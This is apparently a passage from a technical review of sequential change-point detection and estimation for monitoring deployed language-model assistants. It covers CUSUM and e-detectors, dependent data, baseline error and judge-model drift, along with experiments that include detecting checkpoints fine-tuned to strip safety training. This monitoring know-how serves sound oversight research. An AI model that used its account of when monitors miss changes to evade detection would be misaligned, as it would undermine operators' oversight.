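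The sets of plausible change points were much smaller. When the mean moved from 0 to 1 at observation 500 and both distributions were known, the 90% sets contained 12 time points on average, or 9 with the simulation-based version. The sets grow when the monitor has been running for long relative to its average run length, because $r_t$ falls and the threshold for rejecting a candidate rises. In one series, the average size rose from 13 for a change at observation 500 to 22 for a change at observation 20,000.

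In a long-running service, it also matters that the coverage is conditional on the alarm coming after the change. In a simulation with a smaller shift and a change at observation 500, the sets contained the change point in 90% of the runs that met this condition but in only 55% of all runs, because the detector raised a false alarm before the change in about four runs out of ten.

In the experiment closest to monitoring an assistant, a language model classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the share of positive reviews dropped from 75% to 25% at review 500. The procedure assumed only that the share was above 60% before the change and below 40% after it. It raised an alarm at review 534. A drop of 50 percentage points is easy to detect, and a rise from 5% to 8% would leave far more candidates for the time of the change.

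*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, June 2026) removed the need to specify the distributions. The method assumes only that the observations before the change are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the same is true of those after it. To check whether a candidate $t$ is too early, the operator gives each observation a score and converts its rank among the scores since $t$ into a number $p$ between 0 and 1. If no change has occurred since $t$, these numbers are uniformly distributed. The operator multiplies together factors such as $1 + \lambda(p - 0.5)$, where $\lambda$ is a betting rate between −1 and 1 chosen from the earlier data, and drops $t$ if the product becomes too large. With $\lambda = 1$, a $p$ of 0.9 multiplies the product by 1.4 and a $p$ of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. To check whether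 $t$ is too late, the operator runs the same test backwards from $t$.

Saha and Ramdas conclude that detection and localisation "can be decoupled", since the operator can add their method to any detector. This supports the validity of separate designs, but their 2026 method gives a confidence set only for the time of the change, not for its size. A valid set can also be too wide to be useful. A detector that stops quickly collects few observations after the change, and a method applied after the alarm cannot add to them.

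### When waiting is costly

Whether to keep observing after the alarm depends partly on how much the failures harm users. At a failure rate of 8%, the assistant causes about 34 more failures than normal in the first 1,140 conversations. Continuing to 8,200 conversations, to reach a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, causes about 210 further excess failures. The operator may accept these if a failure means a clumsy summary, but if it means dangerous medical advice, the operator should withdraw the new version at the alarm and so stop collecting data from it.

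If the operator serves the new version to only a tenth of users, the estimate still needs the same number of conversations. The same 210 additional failures therefore occur, but over a period ten times as long, which gives the operator time to reconsider before they have all happened.

Many decisions do not need such precision. Suppose the operator withdraws any version that raises the failure rate by more than 1 percentage point. An estimate of 3 points with a standard error of 0.8 is 2.5 standard errors above that limit, though the operator should allow for the upward bias in estimates made after an early alarm. If the limit were 2 points, the same estimate would leave doubt, and about 3,000 conversations would reduce the standard error to half a point.

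An operator who has kept both versions can withdraw the new one immediately and measure the difference offline, by running both on stored prompts and marking the outputs. If each version answers a different random sample, a standard error of 0.3 points takes about 13,500 prompts per version, because the failure rates of both are now uncertain. Giving both versions the same prompts is more efficient. Let $b$ be the share of prompts on which only the new version fails and $c$ the share on which only the old one does. The estimated rise is $b - c$, and its variance with $n$ prompts is

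$$\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}.$$

If the new version fails wherever the old one did and on another 3% of prompts, $b$ is 0.03, $c$ is zero, and about 3,200 prompts are enough. If it also fixes some old failures, so that $b$ is 0.04 and $c$ is 0.01, about 5,500 are needed. No user sees these outputs. If the operator draws the prompts at random, and not from the run of failures that set off the alarm, the detector has not selected them.

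An offline comparison removes most of the need for a joint design, because the detector can then be tuned for speed. The comparison works only if the change lies in the model and the operator still has the old version. A company that rents its model may lose access to the old version. If users start asking harder questions, both versions will fail equally often on the new prompts, and the comparison will show no difference even though the service has got worse. Long conversations are also hard to replay, because a user's second message depends on the first answer. In such cases, an operator who must act at the alarm has to decide beforehand how much delay to accept for a better estimate.

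## Analysis of dependent data, unknown baselines and changing measurements

The delays and standard errors calculated so far assume independent marks, a known baseline and one abrupt, lasting change. A deployed assistant is unlikely to satisfy any of these assumptions. Some violations only make the operator wait longer, but others make false alarms a hundred times as frequent.

### Conversations that resemble one another

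If the operator marks every turn of a conversation, neighbouring marks tend to agree, because a misunderstanding in one turn often spoils the next. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring marks, the lag-one autocorrelation, is 0.5 and halves with each further step. For a long record, the variance of the average is then larger than for independent marks by a factor of

$$1 + 2\,(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots) = 3.$$

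The long-run variance is the variance per observation with this factor included. Tripling it multiplies the standard error of the size estimate by $\sqrt{3}$. After 1,140 marks at a failure rate of 8%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points instead of 0.8, and reducing it to 0.3 points takes about 24,600 marks instead of 8,200.

False alarms increase far more. Let $m$ be the amount by which the CUSUM's running sum drifts down per observation when nothing has changed, and $s^2$ its long-run variance per observation. If we treat the sum as a Brownian motion and ignore the size of single steps, the average run length at threshold $b$ is

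$$\frac{s^2}{2m^2}\left(e^{rb} - 1 - rb\right), \qquad r = \frac{2m}{s^2}.$$

For independent normal data, $r$ is 1, and at a threshold of $\ln 10{,}000$ the bracket is about 9,990. Tripling $s^2$ reduces $r$ to 1/3 and the bracket to 17.5, and it triples the fraction in front. False alarms therefore become $9{,}990/(3 \times 17.5)$, or about 190, times as frequent. For a CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the average run length falls from about 500,000 observations to 2,600. Raising the threshold from 9.2 to 24.3 restores the run length but increases the mean delay from 410 observations to about 1,070.

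Marks from the same user can be correlated even when the lag-one autocorrelation is close to zero, because consecutive conversations in a busy service come from different users. In a group of $k$ marks with correlation $\rho$ between any two, the variance of the average is $1 + (k-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the marks were independent. Five turns of a conversation with a correlation of 0.5 give a factor of 3, and 20 visits by one user in a month with a correlation of only 0.1 give 2.9. Giving each conversation a single mark removes the dependence between turns, and sampling each user at most once removes the dependence between visits.

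Daily cycles need a different remedy. Suppose the failure rate is 4% at night and 6% during the day, with an average of 5%. The CUSUM designed for a rise from 5% to 8% drifts down by 0.0070 per conversation at 5% but by only 0.0020 at 6%, so false alarms will cluster in the daytime. An estimate based only on daytime conversations will show a rise of 1 point when nothing has changed. The operator can avoid both errors by comparing each conversation with the baseline for its hour and estimating the size of any change over whole days.

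*Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) gives a cruder guarantee that requires no model of the dependence between days. The operator calculates one p-value a day, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed, and raises the alarm when it is at most $\alpha$. The probability of a false alarm within $n$ days is at most $n\alpha$, however the days are related. Summing the probabilities of having had no false alarm by each day gives an average run length of at least $1/(2\alpha) + 1/2$. With $\alpha$ at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 500 days, half the figure for independent days. Each p-value must still allow for dependence within its day. Small changes take long to detect because the operator judges each day separately.

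### Likelihood ratios that depend on the past

A more efficient remedy is to put the dependence into the likelihood ratio. For each mark, the operator calculates the probability given the earlier marks, under both the new distribution and the baseline, and divides the first by the second. Suppose each mark depends only on the one before it, with an autocorrelation of 0.5. At a failure rate of 5%, the probability of a failure is 52.5% after a failure and 2.5% after a success. At 8%, they are 54% and 4%.

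| Previous mark | Current mark | Log likelihood ratio, independent marks | Log likelihood ratio, dependent marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| success | failure | +0.470 | +0.470 |
| success | success | −0.032 | −0.016 |
| failure | failure | +0.470 | +0.028 |
| failure | success | −0.032 | −0.032 |

The first failure in a run counts as much as before, but the second adds almost nothing to the sum, because failures often come in runs at either rate. At a failure rate of 8%, the sum rises by an average of 0.0036 per mark instead of 0.0081, so with a threshold of 9.21 the first-order delay is about 2,530 marks instead of 1,140.

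Tartakovsky's theorem on the time to detect and identify a change uses conditional ratios of this kind. The result is asymptotic because the exact problem is intractable for arbitrary error limits. It requires that the operator know the pre-change conditional distribution and that the time of the change be independent of the observations. The second requirement rules out a change caused by the operator's response to earlier failures. His criterion includes delay, false alarms and misidentification, but not estimation error.

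Lai's 1998 theory covers detection alone and allows the new distribution to have an unknown parameter. *Quickest Change Detection with Post-Change Density Estimation* (Liang and Veeravalli, 2023) summarises its conditions. Let $I$ be the average log likelihood ratio per observation after the change. The sum of the log likelihood ratios must rarely exceed $I$ per observation by much, and over long stretches it must rarely fall far below that rate. Independent data satisfy these conditions easily, and so do many dependent processes. The operator searches a window of recent observations for the starting point and parameter value that fit best. For an average run length of $\gamma$, the window must be longer than $\ln\gamma / I$, which is 2,530 marks in the dependent example at $\gamma = 10{,}000$. The search also estimates the parameter, but Lai's theorem does not guarantee that the estimate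 is accurate.

### A baseline estimated from past data

Both theories assume a known baseline, but an operator has to estimate it from a limited record. Suppose the data are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the CUSUM is designed for a shift of 0.2, and the baseline mean is estimated from 400 observations. The standard error of that mean is $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. If the estimate is one standard error too low, observations made before any change will on average lie 0.05 above it, in the direction of the shift.

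With the correct baseline, the sum would drift down by $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$ per observation. With the error, it drifts down by only $0.02 - 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$. In the run-length formula, $r$ falls from 1 to 1/2, and $e^{rb}$ falls from 10,000 to 100 at the threshold of $\ln 10{,}000$. The average run length drops from about 500,000 observations to 19,000, which makes false alarms about 26 times as frequent. An error at least this large in this direction occurs about one time in six.

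An equal error in the other direction almost eliminates false alarms but lengthens the mean delay from 410 observations to about 720. The problem shrinks slowly as the baseline sample grows. With 10,000 baseline observations, a baseline estimate that is off by one standard error towards the change still doubles the frequency of false alarms.

The baseline error also biases the size estimate by the same amount. If the baseline estimate is 0.05 too low, a true shift of 0.2 appears as 0.25. The detector and the estimator share this error, so neither can check the other. After an ordinary false alarm, further observation brings the estimated shift back towards zero. With the wrong baseline, the estimate converges to 0.05 even though nothing has changed, and if the operator treats the baseline as exact, this shift will eventually look statistically certain.

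For the assistant, let $n_0$ be the number of baseline conversations and $n_1$ the number after the change. The variance of the estimated rise is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{n_0} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{n_1}.$$

With fewer than about 5,300 baseline conversations, no amount of data after the change can reduce the standard error to 0.3 points. With 20,000 baseline conversations, reaching 0.3 points takes about 11,100 conversations after the change, compared with 8,200 if the baseline is already known.

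An operator with little baseline data can set the assumed baseline rate at the upper end of its plausible range. This protects against false alarms but delays detection. When estimating the size of a change, the operator should still use the best estimate of the baseline, because the higher value would make every rise look smaller.

### A new distribution of unknown form

A stream of independent failure marks has only one unknown, the failure rate. The distribution of a judge model's scores from 0 to 100 can change in many more ways. For example, very poor answers may become more common while the average stays the same. The operator may not be able to list the possible new distributions in advance.

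Liang and Veeravalli estimate the new distribution during monitoring. Their simpler method estimates a probability density from the last $w$ observations, then divides the estimated density at the next observation by the baseline density there. The logarithm of this ratio goes into an ordinary CUSUM. The estimate excludes the observation being scored, so the expected ratio is at most one if nothing has changed. For each possible change point in a recent window, a second method scores every observation since that point with a density estimated from the others, which takes more computation.

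Both methods assume independent data and a fully known baseline. Liang and Veeravalli proved that they achieve the smallest possible delay to first order as false alarms become rare. At practical false alarm rates, the estimation slows detection. In the simpler method, the average evidence per observation after the change, once the window contains only new data, is at least

$$I - \frac{C}{w^{\beta}},$$

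where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on the density and on how the operator estimates it. For a smooth density of a single score, with a standard kernel estimator, $\beta$ can be 4/5, and halving the loss takes a window about 2.4 times as long. For a list of ten scores per conversation and the same smoothness, $\beta$ is 2/7 and the window must be about 11 times as long. It seems wiser to reduce each conversation to one or two scores first.

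With a symmetric kernel, the mean of the estimated new density is the average of the last $w$ scores. Estimating the whole new distribution therefore gives no better estimate of the change's size than a moving average does, and the theorems do not cover the error in that size estimate.

### E-processes and e-detectors

E-processes allow both dependence and an incompletely known baseline. If nothing has changed, the expected value of an e-process $e_n$ is at most one at any stopping time, including the first time $\tau$ that it reaches a level $b$. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives the one-line proof of Ville's inequality for such processes:

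$$b\,P(\tau < \infty) \le E[e_\tau] \le 1.$$

The probability that an e-process ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the operator watches.

Suppose the operator assumes only that, whatever has happened so far, the next conversation fails with probability at most 5% before the change. Let $X_n$ be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and multiply together the factors

$$L_n = 1 + \lambda\,(X_n - 0.05).$$

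Given the past, each factor has an expected value of at most one, so the product is an e-process. With $\lambda = 0.632$, the factor is 1.6 for a failure and 0.968 for a success. These are the likelihood ratios for a failure rate of 8% against one of 5%, but the argument doesn't require independence or a constant failure rate.

A monitor that has to run indefinitely needs an e-detector, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) introduced in *E-detectors*. The operator starts a new e-process at every conversation and adds them all up. With the factors above, the sum follows the recursion

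$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

If nothing has changed, each e-process contributes at most one to the expected value, so $E[M_T] \le E[T]$ at any stopping time $T$. If the operator stops when $M_n$ reaches $b$, then $b \le E[M_T] \le E[T]$, so the average run length $E[T]$ is at least $b$.

Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proved the stronger guarantee that the probability of a false alarm within the first $t$ observations is at most $t/b$. With $b = 10{,}000$, it is at most 5% by conversation 500. By contrast, a rule that raises the alarm at once half the time and otherwise waits for 20,000 conversations still has an average run length of about 10,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) also warns that a limit on the mean allows false alarms to bunch near the start. Ramdas's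 result also covers an operator who samples only some conversations. The operator can count sampled conversations instead of elapsed time, provided that the decision to sample each one uses only earlier information.

An e-detector does not require independent observations, but its guarantee covers the processes that satisfy the operator's description of the baseline, so that description has to include whatever dependence is normal. In the example with an autocorrelation of 0.5, the long-run failure rate is 5%, but the probability that another failure follows a failure is 52.5%. After a failure, the next factor therefore has an expected value of 1.30 instead of 1, and the guarantee no longer applies.

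Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that the points difference in a game never exceeded 80 and that its mean was at most −1 before the change, and they aimed to detect a mean above 1. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the e-detector raised the alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. They set the threshold without a model of the scores or a simulator.

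For the assistant, these weak assumptions do not necessarily slow detection. If the marks are independent with a failure rate of exactly 5%, the average run length at $b = 10{,}000$ is between 10,000 and about 16,000, because only a failure can raise $M_n$ above the threshold, and each failure multiplies the sum by 1.6. A CUSUM with the same nominal guarantee had an average run length of more than 1.5 million. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when the operator cannot calibrate a CUSUM's threshold.

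A wider baseline slows detection. If the operator allows normal failure rates of up to 6%, a rate of 8% provides only 0.0032 of evidence per conversation instead of 0.0081, and the first-order delay rises from 1,140 to about 2,850 conversations. Uncertainty about the new rate has a smaller effect. The operator can average several e-detectors, each designed for a different rate, and the average is still an e-detector. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the number of e-detectors required depends on the threshold and on the gap between the old and new distributions. With ten, the one designed for the actual new rate has to reach at most ten times the original threshold on its own. This adds at most $\ln 10$ to the log threshold, or about 285 conversations to the original delay of 1,140.

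An e-detector does not estimate the size of a change. A value of 10,000 can come from a large change a few hundred conversations ago or a small one several thousand ago. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, build a detector from estimates of the failure rate. The operator starts a new confidence sequence for the rate at every conversation and raises the alarm when no single rate lies in all the current intervals. If each confidence sequence fails with probability at most $\alpha$, the average run length is at least $1/\alpha$. This also holds for dependent data if the confidence sequences allow for the dependence. The operator does not have to supply a baseline rate.

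*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) compares a confidence sequence that runs forwards from the start with one that runs backwards from the present, and raises an alarm when their intervals no longer overlap. For example, a forward interval of 4% to 6% and a backward interval of 6.1% to 10% would trigger an alarm, and the rise could be anywhere from 0.1 to 6 percentage points.

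*Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Non-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2025) notes that, in this family of detectors, the average run length depends only on the confidence level, while the delay depends on the width of the intervals. The alarm therefore comes when the intervals are just narrow enough to separate, which is too early to estimate the size of the change precisely. The operator also needs a correction such as Saha and Ramdas's to get a valid interval after the alarm.

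### Gradual, temporary and repeated changes

Suppose the assistant's failure rate climbs steadily from 5% to 8% over 10,000 conversations. A CUSUM designed to detect a rate of 8% tends to rise only once the rate passes 6.4%, after about 4,600 conversations. Ignoring chance fluctuations, it then crosses a threshold of 4.2 at about conversation 7,000, when the rate is 7.1%. The average rate since the sum began to rise is about 6.7%, so an operator who used that average would report a rise of 1.7 points, when the current rise is 2.1 points and the eventual rise is 3.

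Here more data do not necessarily make the estimate more accurate. A moving average over the last $w$ conversations lags behind the current rate by half the window, and its variance falls only as $1/w$. In this example the best window is about 2,400 conversations, which gives a lag of 0.37 points and a standard error of 0.52, for a typical total error of 0.63 points. The operator should first decide whether to estimate the current rate, the average harm since the change or the level at which the rate will settle.

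If an operator keeps updating the baseline with recent conversations, a slow deterioration enters the baseline, and both the alarm and the size estimate can miss it. An e-detector with a fixed upper limit of 5% on the rate avoids this problem and still allows the rate to vary below that limit.

Xie and colleagues give the example of a power network that, after a line fails, passes through a series of temporary phases, each with its own distribution. A faulty release of an assistant followed by a partial repair would have a similar effect. If the failure rate rises by 3 points and a repair then removes 2 of them, an average over both periods matches neither the initial 3-point rise nor the 1-point rise that remains. A rise that lasts only 300 conversations will often end before a CUSUM with a mean delay of 410 conversations has detected it.

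After each lasting change, the operator needs a new baseline before monitoring can resume. A few hundred conversations are not enough to estimate it, as the 26-fold increase in false alarms showed. If releases come every few thousand conversations, or overlap as they do in real products, the system may never be stable for long enough.

### What users ask and how the model answers

The overall failure rate can rise without any change in the model. For example, if the model fails on 2.5% of easy questions and 15% of hard ones, the overall rate rises when users ask a larger share of hard questions.

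| | Failure rate, easy questions | Failure rate, hard questions | Share of hard questions | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.5% | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| Users ask harder questions | 2.5% | 15% | 44% | 8% |
| The model gets worse | 2.5% | 30% | 20% | 8% |

A CUSUM on all the marks cannot distinguish the last two cases. In both, the failure rate that users experience really does rise by 3 percentage points, but withdrawing the new version helps only if the model has got worse. The operator can tell the cases apart by using a separate baseline for each type of question and calculating the failure rate for a fixed mix of types. With 80% easy and 20% hard questions, this adjusted rate stays at 5% if only the users have changed and rises to 8% if the model has got worse. The adjustment works only for differences that the operator has classified. If the hard questions become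 harder, the adjusted rate rises even when the model has not changed.

Running the same test prompts at regular intervals removes the users' influence. But if half the test prompts are hard, the decline shown in the table raises the failure rate on the test set from 8.75% to 16.25%. That rise of 7.5 points is two and a half times the rise in real use. It is also easier to detect. If the operator draws prompts at random from the set, the first-order delay is about 320 marks instead of 1,140. A test set full of prompts that are sensitive to the change therefore helps detect it but overstates its size in real use, unless the operator reweights the results to match real use.

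Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of use that are missing from the test set, such as long conversations or a particular language. Running the same 200 prompts every day for a month produces 6,000 marks but still covers only 200 prompts. The extra runs average out the randomness in the model's answers, but they don't reduce the error from the choice of prompts.

Sometimes the operator changes the measurement on purpose, for example by using an inexpensive judge model most of the time and human raters when something looks wrong. Lubenia and Banerjee (2026), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, analyse the choice among several measurements when the operator can take only one at a time. With two measurements, their rule uses the more informative one while the running sum is above zero. When the sum falls below zero, the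 rule switches to the other and may then stop measuring for a while.

Since the new distribution is unknown, Lubenia and Banerjee calculate the likelihood ratios using the least favourable distribution in each set of possibilities, meaning the one that is hardest to detect. If the assistant's new failure rate could be anything from 8% upwards, the least favourable rate would be 8%. They prove that, to first order, the rule has the smallest possible worst-case delay under limits on the average run length and on how often the operator uses each measurement before the change.

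The rule covers detection only and requires a known baseline for each measurement. To estimate the size of a change, the operator has to compare human ratings with the human baseline and the judge model's marks with the judge model's baseline. If the ratings and marks were pooled, a switch between human raters and the judge model would look like a change in the assistant. Drift in the judge model would also look like a change in the assistant.

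### Xie's proposal to condition on the past

The remedies for dependence, daily cycles and different types of question all compare an observation with what is normal in its circumstances. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes a general framework of this kind. For each interaction, the operator records the prompt with its context, the model's answer and any feedback from users or tools. The prompt may depend on the whole history of interactions, since users react to earlier answers. The answer has a conditional distribution given the prompt and that history. The operator reduces each interaction to a score $Z_t$, such as a failure mark, a calibration error or a human correction.

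In the simplest version, $Z_t$ has one distribution before the change and another after it. For deployed models, Xie considers it more relevant to monitor the conditional distribution of $Z_t$ given the past, and allows this distribution to keep evolving after the change. The change may come from the prompts, users, model, retrieval system, tools, feedback or refusal policy. An alarm could lead operators to recalibrate the model, audit it, call for human review or suspend a feature. Xie also argues that after an alarm, operators should suspend old guarantees about the model's uncertainty and rebuild them for the new conditions.

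This describes a deployed assistant more realistically than a stream of i.i.d. marks does. However, it is proposed in a discussion article without experiments, and it leaves the hardest practical step, estimating a baseline for every set of circumstances, to the operator. With 24 hours and five types of question there are 120 combinations, so 400 conversations for each would take 48,000. A statistical model that shares information between combinations would need fewer, but its errors would again affect both the alarm and the estimated size of the change.

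The operator also has to choose carefully how much of the past the conditional baseline uses. If it predicts the next mark from the failure rate in the last thousand conversations, the prediction soon adapts to a rate of 8%, and the new marks no longer look unusual. The baseline has to describe normal dependence without adapting to the change. The size of the change also becomes a set of differences, one for each circumstance, and combining them into a single number requires choosing weights, as with easy and hard questions.

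### What remains of the joint designs

The trade-off between speed and precision also holds for dependent data. Suppose correlation multiplies the long-run variance by $\kappa$. To first order, a detector that allows for this takes $\kappa$ times as many observations to detect a change at the same average run length, and the estimator needs $\kappa$ times as many for the same standard error. The operator therefore waits longer for an alarm, but for a shift in the mean of normal data the two effects cancel in the relative standard error, which is still 23% at the alarm for an average run length of 10,000. The argument for storing all the marks also holds, because the data processing inequality applies to any distribution.

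The exact optimal rule is harder to extend to dependent data. Reinhard and Zoubir's sequential model allows dependent observations, but the rule needs prior distributions, a complete model of the data and a fixed-size summary of past observations that includes everything relevant to the next one. Such a summary exists when each mark depends only on the previous mark. It has to include the latest mark and how often failures follow failures, which enlarges the grid on which the operator solves the Bellman equation. No comparable summary is obvious for users who return after days or for conversations that build on earlier answers.

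Using the rule for independent data on dependent data would undermine its main advantage. If the true long-run variance is three times the assumed one, the operator stops when the calculated squared error meets the limit, but the actual squared error is about three times as large. A separate design with the same mistake also gives a misleading standard error, but its stopping time does not depend on that standard error.

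Robust statistics offers a partial answer. A robust design minimises the worst error over a set of possible distributions. *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) explains that such a design tolerates uncertainty instead of reducing it. If the set is too small, it gives no protection, and if it is too large, the design works badly under normal conditions. Reinhard and Zoubir describe work on robust joint designs as "rather scarce". They cite two studies of uncertain prior probabilities and a few of uncertain data distributions, including one on sensor networks with non-Gaussian noise.

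*Minimax Optimal Procedures for Joint Detection and Estimation* (Reinhard, Fauß and Zoubir, 2026) is the most complete treatment. It assumes a fixed sample size and known priors, but allows the density of the data to lie anywhere within a band around the assumed one. In its example, the assumed density is normal with variance 1, and the mean is zero under $H_0$ and between 1 and 6 under $H_1$. The true density can be between 0.8 and 1.5 times the assumed density at every point. Reinhard et al. limited false alarms to 5% and misses to about 30%, and ran a million simulations.

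| Design | True densities | False alarms | Misses | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint | as assumed | 5.0% | 30.5% | 0.455 |
| Ordinary joint | worst case for detection | 7.4% | 35.7% | 0.477 |
| Ordinary joint | worst case for false alarms and estimation | 7.4% | 29.1% | 0.617 |
| Robust joint | as assumed | 3.3% | 25.7% | 0.511 |
| Robust joint | worst case for detection | 5.0% | 30.5% | 0.540 |
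| Robust joint | worst case for false alarms and estimation | 5.0% | 23.3% | 0.690 |

In the worst case, the robust design keeps both detection errors at their limits, while the ordinary design exceeds them. But the robust design's estimates have about 12% more squared error, both under the assumed densities and in the worst case for estimation. Reinhard and colleagues explain that the robust design must reserve part of its allowance of extra misses for unfavourable distributions, which leaves less to trade for precision.

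The other version minimises a weighted sum of errors. With a narrower band, from 0.8 to 1.2, the robust design reduced the worst-case sum only from 0.466 to 0.446, and it did so by raising no false alarms and missing more than two-thirds of the signals. This happened because the weights stayed fixed while the worst-case errors changed. An operator would do better to set explicit limits on false alarms and misses.

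Neither version covers a change at an unknown time. The band describes errors in the distribution of the data, not dependence between observations. Reinhard and Zoubir see realistic and tractable models of uncertainty as the first step towards robust sequential joint designs, because the distributions may also vary over time.

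## Experiments with changes introduced into language models

Detectors need testing on real model outputs, which satisfy few of the assumptions behind the theorems. An experimenter who changes the model partway through a stream of outputs knows exactly when the change happened, and can therefore count false alarms and measure delays. Outside observers of commercial services rarely know when a change happened.

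### Two versions answering the same prompts

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, gave two versions of a model the same prompts. A scoring function rated each answer for toxicity or translation quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Their test is an e-process that starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each prompt, multiplies it by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}},$$

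where $b$ is the old version's score and $b'$ the new version's. The function $\phi$ is a small neural network, which the operator keeps retraining on earlier scores so that the wealth grows quickly if the versions differ. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between the two score distributions that the operator is willing to ignore. The operator declares a change when the wealth reaches 20, which keeps the false alarm probability at or below 5%.

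In their toxicity experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training and produced ten altered checkpoints of each. On Llama 3, with the tolerance set to zero, the test detected even the least altered checkpoints in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had changed more. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

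The translation experiment compared Llama 3, which had a mean score of 0.168, with Aya-23, a multilingual model with a mean score of 0.297. The tolerance was set to the difference that adding a few worked examples to the prompt made to Llama 3's own scores. The test detected the change of model in nearly all of the 32 runs after 100 prompts.

A tolerance suits operators who expect small side effects from every update, but it makes small changes much harder to detect. For failure marks, the difference that $\epsilon$ limits is roughly the difference between the failure rates, so the assistant's rise from 5% to 8% counts as 0.03. If the two versions fail on unrelated prompts, even the best bet increases the logarithm of the wealth by only 0.0037 per prompt, and an alarm takes about 800 prompts with no tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 subtracts 0.01 per prompt, so the wealth shrinks on average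 and the test will probably never detect the rise, even though it is three times the tolerance. Detection is much easier if the new version fails wherever the old one did and on another 3% of prompts, because the best bet then adds about 0.02 per prompt, more than the tolerance subtracts.

Richter and colleagues estimated the distance between the versions separately, and the precision of that estimate had no influence on when the test stopped. The wealth itself does imply a lower limit on the distance. A tolerance of $\epsilon$ reduces the logarithm of the wealth by $\epsilon n$ over $n$ prompts, so a wealth of $W$ without tolerance would have been enough for an alarm at any tolerance up to

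$$\frac{\ln W - \ln 20}{n}.$$

With 95% confidence, the true distance is larger than this limit. But the limit is zero when $W$ first reaches 20, so the operator learns from the alarm that the versions differ, but almost nothing about the size of the difference.

The two versions differ from the first prompt, so these experiments have no change point. They are closer to Wald's test of a constant failure rate than to monitoring a stream.

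### A falling score with two possible causes

Many companies monitor a product by having a judge model score its outputs and tracking the average score. Suppose the average falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The product may have got worse, or the judge's supplier may have updated the judge so that it gives the same answers lower scores. Both causes can produce the same distribution of scores, so a detector that uses only those scores cannot tell them apart, however long it runs.

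*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adds a stream of fixed items, called anchors. Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside 200 of them with human ratings. At every fifth position in the product stream, the current judge scores one anchor chosen at random, and the operator records the gap between its score and the human rating. Because the anchors are fixed, a change in the judge can shift this gap but a worse product cannot. An e-process on the gaps tests for a shift in either direction.

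The product's own monitor uses a cheap judge to score every output and a more expensive judge, which Li treats as the reference, to score a random 30% of them. It runs a separate e-process for each combination of topic and rating criterion, which Li found necessary because a decline confined to one topic disappeared in the overall average. With a single e-process per criterion, the monitor never detected a mild decline of this kind, even when the expensive judge scored 30% of the outputs.

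A stricter judge lowers the scores in both streams, so both monitors may raise an alarm, in either order. Li therefore uses a guard window of $W$ items. When the product monitor raises an alarm, the operator waits up to $W$ more items for an alarm from the anchors, unless one has already occurred. If the anchors raise an alarm before the window ends, the operator concludes that the judge has changed. Otherwise, the operator concludes that the product has changed. For example, with $W = 300$ and a product alarm at item 700, an anchor alarm at item 950 would lead the operator to conclude that the judge has changed, but one at item 1,050 would come too late.

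Li tested the method on ratings of assistant answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and ratings of summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each condition had 60 streams, and each stream had 1,200 items with a change at item 300. Each monitor was allowed a false alarm probability of 10%. The table gives the results with a guard window of 300.

| Change | Dataset | Correct verdicts | Median delay of the anchor alarm |
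|---|---|---|---|
| Different model as judge | HelpSteer2 | 60 of 60 | 498 items |
| Different model as judge | TL;DR | 50 of 60 | 555 items |
| Stricter scoring prompt | HelpSteer2 | 110 of 120 | 370 items |
| Stricter scoring prompt | TL;DR | 120 of 120 | 205 items |
| Worse product | HelpSteer2 | 41 of 60 | – |
| Worse product | TL;DR | 56 of 60 | – |

With no change, 58 of 60 streams in each dataset ended without an alarm.

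The 60 out of 60 result needs careful interpretation because the product monitor tests only for declines, and the replacement judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash in place of Gemini 3.1 Pro, was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on any criterion. A more lenient judge could hardly have triggered the monitor, and Li acknowledges that the absence of wrong verdicts is partly built into the experiment. In Li's comparison with other detectors, the anchors detected the same update in 58 of 60 streams (97%). In the other two, the anchor alarm probably came before the change.

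The stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowers the product scores. Under this prompt, the same judge had to penalise every error and choose the lower score when in doubt, which reduced most HelpSteer2 scores by 0.04 to 0.15. The method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 streams with a guard window of 50, in 18 with a window of 150, and in 10 with a window of 300. In half of the streams the product had also got worse. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there, arguing that nobody should trust the product scores until the judge has been checked, so the product's decline goes unreported for the time being.

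A wide window delays confirmation that the product has declined. In Li's tests of the product monitor at the same sampling rate, the median alarm on HelpSteer2 came about 585 items after the change. With a window of 300, the operator would learn that the product had declined after about 885 items, just before the stream ended. A narrow window is safe only if the anchors reveal a change in the judge quickly. When Li used 50 anchors and checked one every 20 items, with a window of 50 and an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams.

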